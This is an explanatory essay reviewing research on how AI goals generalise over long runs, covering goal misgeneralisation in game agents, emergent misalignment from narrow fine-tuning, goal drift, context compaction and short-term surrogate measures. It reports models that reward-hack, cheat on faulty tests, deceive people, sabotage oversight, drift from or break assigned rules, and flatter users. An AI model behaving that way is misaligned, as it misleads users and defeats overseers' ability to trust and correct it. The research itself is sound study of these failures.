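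## Experiments in which the wrong goal generalised

Researchers have repeatedly rewarded an agent for exactly what they wanted, changed its surroundings, and found that it competently pursued something else. Most of these experiments changed what the agent encountered but not how long it ran, so they are evidence about unfamiliar situations in general. A few ran the agent for much longer than any training run, and those are direct evidence about how the business agent might behave in its second year.

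### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. A program generated the levels, and their variety kept the agents from memorising a route. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

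The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still as that share rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. A little variety was enough in this game, but someone had to think of moving the coin. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on it.

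The CoinRun agent's learned behaviour is better described as moving right than as reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent got that far, it went through the wall and kept moving right. Training also used a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict future reward and guides changes to the policy. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions. It had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had.

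Another of their games tested whether an agent would come to value something that was only a means to reward. The agent earned points for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A business agent trained on firms short of cash might similarly keep accumulating cash long after the firm had enough.

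It is hard to guess in advance which substitute goal an agent will learn. One agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Colour mattered more than shape in that experiment, but shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem by having the agent consider several possible rewards. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and an algorithm compared the new images with the old ones. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with that candidate as its reward. The researchers tested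 it and three other agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% is only slightly better than the result in the first row, and the difference may come entirely from avoiding monsters. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their own agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

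The method is an improvement, but it needs images from the new situation before the agent acts there, and the business agent's developers have no images of its second year. The algorithm must also include the intended goal among its candidates, which is easier when only two goals are plausible. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on one game, and their company keeps the algorithm proprietary.

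### Longer episodes in a gridworld

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments changed only the length of the episode. The agent moved around a 14 by 14 grid that initially held five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple was worth 1 point. The agent lost a point when a monster caught it, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappeared. Picking up a shield earned no points. The best policy was therefore to concentrate on shields while there were monsters and on apples once the monsters were gone.

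The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, some on 100 and some on 200, with ten random seeds for each length. They dropped the best and worst agent in each group and tested the rest in 100 episodes of 200 steps. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters had gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

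There were almost always monsters on the grid during the first 25 steps, but later in a 200-step test the agents had often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had rarely encountered this situation in training, and they reached it simply by running for longer and playing well. They kept collecting shields even though there was nothing left to protect them from.

Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would all have scored well in the short episodes, from wanting shields only while there are monsters to always preferring shields to apples. The 25-step agents fell between the two, since they collected some apples after the monsters had gone, but fewer than the other agents did.

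The short episodes contained the information needed to learn the right goal. In training, the agents received a point for each apple they ate and none for picking up a shield, so anyone who read the record of rewards could have worked out that shields were useful only against monsters. But reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to score better in the situations that arise in training, and a policy can score well in those without treating shields as useful only against monsters.

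Training might only weakly correct an agent that values shields too highly. For example, if all the monsters are gone before step 25 in one training episode out of 100, and the agent misses one apple each time, it loses an average of 0.01 points per episode. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped much either. Each agent trained for at least three billion steps, or at least 120 million episodes for the 25-step agents, and its performance had levelled off by then.

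Episode length probably did not matter in itself. Agents trained on 100-step episodes coped well with 200 steps because they had already experienced a grid without monsters. Some 25-step episodes that *began* without monsters might have taught the same lesson, though Shah and colleagues did not report trying this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a longer run can expose a wrong goal, but weaker evidence that training must last as long as deployment.

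The result also counts against the forecast that a system's long-run goal is its training objective extended over a longer period. Agents pursuing that objective over 200 steps instead of 25 would have eaten many more apples. After step 25, the agents kept acting on a preference that had been useful early on, rather than becoming aimless. Similarly, if every simulated firm in the business agent's training starts with creditors demanding payment, the agent might learn to hoard cash and still hoard it in year three, when the firm has no debts. If its developers foresaw this problem, they could guard against it with 30-day tasks that begin with a debt-free firm.

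A second gridworld had no episodes at all. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and it went on learning as it acted. The grid held at most ten trees. Whenever there were fewer, the chance that a new one would appear at each step depended on the number *n* still standing:

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), but never less than one in a million.

The chance of a tree growing back was about 29% with nine trees standing, about 17% with three, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave most of the trees alone when there were few. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, the trees never grew back after the agent had cut them all down.

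The agent corrected its own mistakes by continuing to learn on the job, as one might hope, but only where the damage was reversible. It is less clear whether it had a wrong *goal*. Shah and colleagues say that its early behaviour fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent may also not have learned what happens to a forest with few trees, in which case learning this would have corrected its behaviour without changing its goal.

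### Narrow training and broad changes

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of generalisation *emergent misalignment*, and it has little to do with time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

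Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. A reasoning model, o3-mini, also became more malicious in general when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers, even though a score contains much less information than a written example.

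The models seem to have learned something about the kind of character who gives such answers. *Emergent misalignment* largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In that context, writing the code no longer implied bad intentions.

Evidence from inside the networks supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In the work on the persona subspace, removing a group of such patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had not received the harmful training raised the rate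 to as much as 45.4%.

These characters appear to come from the models' pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, some of the bad answers reflect a loss of this ability as well as a change of character.

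A broad change may not last, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that the insecure code had caused.

Developers rarely train a model to give bad advice on purpose, but they may accidentally encourage *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though it did not make the model malicious in general. In a simpler coding environment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that reward hacking increased misalignment across its tests. Fixing the loopholes reduced the effect, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions present the cheating as acceptable. The researchers also tried to get the same result by first training the model on invented documents. The model's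 behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief, but the misalignment spread anyway.

The two results come from different tests and training set-ups, so the difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Both suggest that letting the business agent exploit faulty accounting software in training could also change how it behaves outside accounting. But none of these experiments varied how long a model ran, so they provide no evidence of what a model that recommends a bank robbery in one answer would pursue over a year.

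### Questions labelled with future years

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose behaviour depended on the date. They used multiple-choice questions, each labelled with a year from 2024 to 2027. They first trained a small model to imitate a mixture of three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Most of the examples came from the 2024 policy.

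They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled 2025, and the model switched to the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After more training on questions labelled 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round improved its accuracy on questions labelled with the year it had just been trained on. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero, although they were of the same kind.

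This resembles the goal with a date in it from Goodman's riddle, except that the date keeps moving. Regular retraining on recent tasks, which developers might hope would remove unwanted behaviour, appeared to work every time, but the model still refused whatever came next. The researchers built that outcome in, since none of the three policies ever answered a question about 2027. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce it.

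Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of this training, which applies to any set of goals that earn the same reward. Let *wᵢ* be the probability that the model follows policy *i*, *rᵢ* that policy's average reward, and *R* the average reward of the whole mixture. Each policy has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and training changes that score at the rate

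wᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

Suppose the business agent begins with a 40% chance of pursuing profit over 30 days, a 20% chance of pursuing profit without a time limit, and a 40% chance of doing something useless. The first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so *R* is 0.6. The score of the 30-day policy rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and that of the unlimited policy at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the 30-day policy's lead grows even though both policies earn the same reward. In this simple model, training most strengthens whichever of the highest-reward goals was more likely at the start. Training a real network can also change the policies themselves, which this calculation ignores.

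### Assigned goals over long runs

A language-model agent usually gets its task from written instructions, but it may stop following them over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this *goal drift* in *Technical Report*. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. The models then received news articles and client messages that favoured the opposite goal but contained no order to switch to it.

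The main measure, a drift score, compares each run with one that had no such pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 under the emissions goal. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift considerably.

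In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer this phase lasted, the worse most of them were at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

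One possible cause was that the instructions had become too distant. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the models' own responses with meaningless sentences. Drift grew with the number of these sentences, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

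If the explanation is right, an agent can drift without acquiring a new goal. For example, a business agent that spent six months cutting costs might keep cutting them after the owner asked for growth, because its records are full of cost-cutting.

Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when other models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of this test. Replacing a business agent that has drifted might therefore help little if the replacement works from the same history.

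Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini often failed to reinvest money from existing shares until the instructions explicitly said to do so, after which it followed its goal consistently.

Values learned in training can also gradually override an assigned goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. In one test, the rule required GPT-5 mini to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while comments in the code gave security reasons for checking again. A second model looked for deliberate violations and found none on the first task, but by the ninth GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5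 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule.

The GPT-5 mini result comes closer than the investment experiments to showing how a learned preference might emerge over time. The model seems to have acquired a concern for security in training, and that concern increasingly affected its choices as the arguments accumulated. However, 12 small tasks under constant pressure are very different from a year of running a business. The investment experiments are also relevant to time horizon because they lengthened the run, but they tested whether agents kept a goal from their instructions, not what agents would pursue without instructions.

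### Goals, habits and misleading features

Some of these results may be describable without the word "goal". Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, much as Barak and Edelman do, and count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well. The definition is therefore easy to apply, but it also covers some odd cases.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. Each sample problem contained two unknown numbers, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both before answering. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could equally say it copied the format of the samples.

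Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves were in snow. The program then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues write that one can interpret this as a goal of detecting snow. Most researchers would call it reliance on a misleading feature, and the word "goal" adds little, because the program does nothing to bring about snow.

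Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this failure resembles an image classifier misreading a picture, but they argue that in reinforcement learning an agent's skill can be distinguished from its goal. In their account, skill is roughly an understanding of how the environment works, and the goal is what the agent treats as valuable there. The CoinRun agent did more than misread a picture, because it dodged monsters in levels it had never seen while heading somewhere useless. But it also ran through the wall at the end of the level, where an agent whose goal was to reach the end would have stopped. This suggests a habit of moving right, combined with skill at avoiding obstacles.

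Goals and habits lead to different predictions. If the researchers built levels with the end on the left, an agent with the goal of reaching the end should turn round, while one with a habit of moving right should not. If a bank refused a loan, a business agent that aims to own as much property as possible would look for other ways to buy it, while one that habitually signs leases might stop.

Another DeepMind agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it lost points for each mistake and could see the losses. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its skill at navigating made the outcome worse, whether it had a goal of following its partner or a habit of doing so.

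Language models add another complication because they have already learned associations from text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in a gridworld. The agent always fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door, but its behaviour was also affected by an object that looked like a goal but was worth nothing. The researchers suspect that it associated keys with progress in games. If so, its assigned goal and this earlier association both influenced its route, and no single goal would fully explain the route it took.

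These experiments also provide little evidence of how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, though the failure in the agent that followed its partner was unplanned.

### Less coherent failures on longer tasks

A different objection is that capable AI systems may fail without consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

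error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose the best plan for a firm is to reinvest 50% of its profit. An agent that always reinvests 30% has a squared bias of 20² = 400 and no variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0, and it looks like an agent with the wrong aim. An agent that reinvests 30% in half its attempts and 70% in the other half averages 50%, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 400. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1, and it looks merely unreliable.

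Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could have explained this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much less coherent but about equally accurate.

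Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

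From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They found that averaging many answers reduces variance, but point out that this is often impossible when actions have lasting effects. For example, the business agent can't run the same month 30 times and average the results.

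This is the most direct evidence against expecting an agent to have a stable long-term goal just because its task is long. But error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while the agent becomes more reliable. If an agent's squared bias falls from 80 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 15, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink. Their experiments largely did not measure misaligned goals of that kind. Bias also does not always indicate a goal. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed some long tasks on every attempt, which may only mean that it lacked the skill to do them.

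Brown and Young found in their mazes that small trained agents can have fairly consistent preferences in unfamiliar settings, though the episodes were short. A measure based on repeated attempts can also miss consistency *within* an attempt. Suppose 100 copies of the business agent each ran a firm for ten years, and half hoarded cash throughout while the other half opened as many shops as they could. Much of the error would count as variance because the results would differ greatly between copies, even though each copy pursued the same wrong goal for all ten years.

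## Short-term measures inside larger systems

So far, the business agent has been a single model that runs a firm. Its owner could instead have one model set prices, another answer customer emails and a third keep the accounts, and grade each on results that arrive within a week. The owner would remain responsible for the ten-year plan, and no model would need a goal beyond its own task, which fits Barak and Edelman's case for short-term AI.

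This works only if good weekly results lead to good results later. Online platforms face the same problem, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities had learned about it. Platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, but their experiments typically last between three days and three months. In the standard case, a company changes how it ranks posts, counts clicks, likes and return visits for seven days, and then has to predict how many people will use the service daily six months later. The seven-day counts are *surrogates*, short-term measurements that stand in for a long-term result.

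### What a surrogate has to capture

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 when a surrogate can replace the real result in a medical trial. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistics, his basic requirement was that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true result. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions for this. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the true result, and the true result must depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the demanding one. If W is the action, S the surrogate and Y the long-term result, then

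P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The condition is that, once we know the surrogate, also knowing which action someone took does not help us predict the long-term result. This holds if the action affects the long-term result only through the surrogate and no hidden factor affects both. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

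Several measurements together can come closer to the standard than one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks, but without making anyone want the product. Someone who also measured how long visitors stayed on the website would be less likely to mistake the clickbait for a success.

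Their method combines such measurements using two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term result. The second is historical and records both short-term and long-term results, but not who received the treatment. From the historical data one calculates the *surrogate index*,

index(s, x) = the average of Y among people with short-term results s and background x.

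One then compares the average index of the treated and untreated people in the experiment. The difference equals the treatment's long-term effect if three assumptions hold. First, no hidden factor may influence who receives the treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's fourth condition must hold. Third, the historical link between short-term and long-term results must also apply to the people in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

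Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had assigned welfare recipients at random and had nine years of employment records. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. They estimated this effect using only the first 18 months of Riverside data. Assuming that the early effect would continue gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was far too high because the effect faded. A surrogate index based on records from three other parts of California gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

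Much of this success depended on the assumptions. Without assuming Prentice's condition, the same 18 months of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues could check the condition only because they had the later records, which showed that knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to a prediction based on the first 18 months of results.

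### A discount that works for a week

Suppose the firm grades its pricing model on how many new customers buy again within a week, while the owner cares about how many are still customers after a year. In the firm's records, 60% of those who bought again within a week were still customers a year later, compared with 20% of the others. The model starts offering a discount, and the share who buy again rises from 40% to 60%. The surrogate index predicts the following retention rates:

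- without the discount, 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%
- with the discount, 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

The discount seems to raise retention by 8 points. But suppose the model promotes it with daily messages that annoy everyone, including the people who buy. After a year, only 45% of those who bought again are still customers, and only 10% of the others:

0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10% = 31%.

The firm's retention has fallen by 5 points, and the pricing model has received its best grades so far. The messages affected loyalty directly as well as through the second purchase, so Prentice's condition failed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) relies on that condition when it assumes that a real firm's discounts affect long-term retention and revenue only through early results, such as how much content customers consume.

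The prediction can also fail when the messages annoy nobody. Perhaps some customers both buy again and stay because they like the shop. The discount persuades 20 more people in every 100 to buy again, but it doesn't make them like the shop more, so they still stay at the 20% rate. Retention remains at 36% instead of rising to the 44% that the index predicted. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause can make the index's prediction wrong even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. In the worst case, known as the *surrogate paradox*, the treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the long-term result.

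### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People have died because of the surrogate paradox. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, which doctors could confirm with a portable recorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

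Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs improved the measurement but increased the kind of death it was supposed to predict. Either the drugs did harm by some other route or suppressing the beats was itself harmful, and doctors could not have told which from the recorder. Without a placebo group, they might easily have blamed the extra deaths on the patients' heart disease.

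*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's own result from patients who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. This is a failure of comparability. A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment but not for another, so a company that has validated a measurement for one kind of decision still has to check it before using it for another.

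### How often short-term results mislead firms

Most of the specialists consulted by Sigerson and colleagues did not think that short-term and long-term effects often point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Simple measures often did as well as complicated ones.

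The exceptions often involved content quality. Facebook weakened its quality controls for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it recovered and rose above that of a comparison group.

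The overall record is encouraging for firms that use short-term measures, though it probably understates the risk. Two months is still a short time, and because companies stop obviously harmful experiments early, they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop. At Netflix's rate, a company that ran 10,000 experiments a year would have decided about 500 of them differently after two months.

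The record also comes mostly from changes that people designed. One participant gave the example of a team that starts to aim at the surrogate itself. If people who return within seven days tend to stay for 60 days, the team can send everyone a notification every seven days. More people return on the seventh day, but returning may no longer predict staying. Training a pricing model on weekly purchases automates the search for such actions and may try far more of them than a human team could. The firm's past experiments are then a poor guide to how well its surrogate will work.

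### Ratings of single replies

AI companies train assistants partly on surrogate measures. People compare two replies and choose the better one, and training makes similar replies more likely. They give this rating immediately, but the effect on the user's life may take months to appear. Two papers from 2026 argue that such ratings don't capture users' long-term welfare.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how AI affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control. One example is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first but whose expertise gradually declined. Denton and colleagues argue that ratings capture the immediate benefits of such tools but miss the later harms. Some of the findings they review are favourable. Companion chatbots reduced chronic loneliness in people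 who already had a moderate number of social contacts, and carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning. They also write that current training methods are not the only cause of the harms they describe.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask companies to offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term well-being, using delayed measures such as whether users regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals. Users could choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think with them or challenge them. The authors draw on other researchers' studies, which found that models endorse questionable accounts of a situation more often than people do, that users readily follow a model's personal advice without becoming happier, and that flattering models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others.

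These studies measured flattery, dependence and well-being. They did not test whether training on immediate ratings causes much of the harm, though this is plausible. Like the pricing model's daily messages, flattery would improve the measurement while doing damage in another way. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on immediate ratings and one on what users said a month later, then randomly assign users to each and follow them for a year. Training on the later responses would be difficult because delayed results are scarce and many other things affect them, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Raters could instead judge each reply by its likely later effects, a form of far-sighted approval, but the training would then depend on the raters' predictions.

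If the two papers are right, an assistant can harm people over years just by pleasing them in each reply, without having any long-term goal. A test for long-term plans would not detect the problem.

### A long-term goal that no part has

Conversely, a system as a whole may have a long-term goal that none of its parts has. Suppose that every Monday a firm's software opens a file containing one instruction, to increase the floor space the firm owns. The software prompts one model to find a building, another to check the price and a third to write an offer. Each model works for an hour, keeps no memory of the task and was trained only on tasks of that length. Over ten years the firm keeps buying buildings, and when a bank refuses a loan, the software prompts a model to find another bank.

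The firm has the long-term goal of acquiring property under the behavioural definition of a goal, because that goal best explains what it does, even though no single model has it. Limiting how far ahead each part of a system looks therefore doesn't prevent the whole system from having long-term goals.

In this example somebody wrote the instruction, and anyone with access to the file can read or delete it, so it is much easier to control than a goal hidden in a network's weights. A goal that nobody wrote down would be more worrying, and selection could produce one. If the firm keeps whichever procedures earned most last quarter, it selects for results over a quarter even though each model's training covered an hour. Krueger and colleagues saw a small version of this when population-based training led agents to give up immediate reward for later reward.

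A goal might also enter through the system's memory. Chen and colleagues stress in their survey that the length of a task is separate from the amount of text a model can read at once, because the surrounding software can carry a long task through many short contexts. It usually does this by *compaction*. When the history gets too long, a model writes a summary, the software discards most of the rest, and the agent continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use this method, and that it shortens the history by 90–99%.

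A summary can add information as well as lose it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries in widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The model that writes the summary may therefore make up a plan, and the agent that reads it can't distinguish the plan from an established fact. In the divided firm, a stray suggestion about a second shop could become "next step: open a second shop" and persist in later summaries. The paper shows how unsupported plans get into summaries, but not that a system would pursue one for years.

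Developers can also train the model to write the summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a training attempt continues through several summaries, and the model learns to write them while learning to do the task. The model can therefore be rewarded for a good summary because of what happens after it has lost the original text. This makes the training horizon longer than a single context.

### Rules lost in summaries

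Most of the evidence on compaction concerns instructions that disappear. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would require breaking the rule. A program checked what each agent did, for example by reading the address on the email. The main experiment covered nine rules, seven models and 1,323 runs.

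No agent broke its rule when it could see the full history. After the history was summarised once, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Three models then judged 81 of the summaries on whether they still included the rule. No agent broke the rule when its summary included it, but 40% did when it was missing. The length of the history alone did not cause the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout a long unsummarised history, broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and obeyed it again when he put it back.

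Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using five rules specific to an organisation and 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% broke the rule | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the runs when DeepSeek or Claude wrote the summary. The result depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted.

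These failures don't suggest that the agents had acquired a new goal. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so an agent that lost its rule was mostly doing what it would have done without one. The losses were also much larger for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, than for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing customers' social security numbers. The test conditions were harsh because Chen kept the summaries very short. Rules did not disappear if they were in the system message, which many agent programs preserve.

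Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses in more realistic work. Agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, which forbade copying the original, basing their code on it or using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet the scores of the two models with the largest contexts hardly changed with how often the software summarised. The agents could reread their code from the disk, but the rules existed only in the discarded text. In records of real users' sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build.

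The rule counts come from only two programming tasks, and an agent that has lost a rule may not go on to break it. But the finding suggests that anyone who monitors a larger system by its results could fail to notice that a rule has been lost. The divided firm, for example, could meet every weekly target after its agents had lost the owner's instruction not to mislead suppliers.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

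Parts of a system can also influence each other through the work they share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

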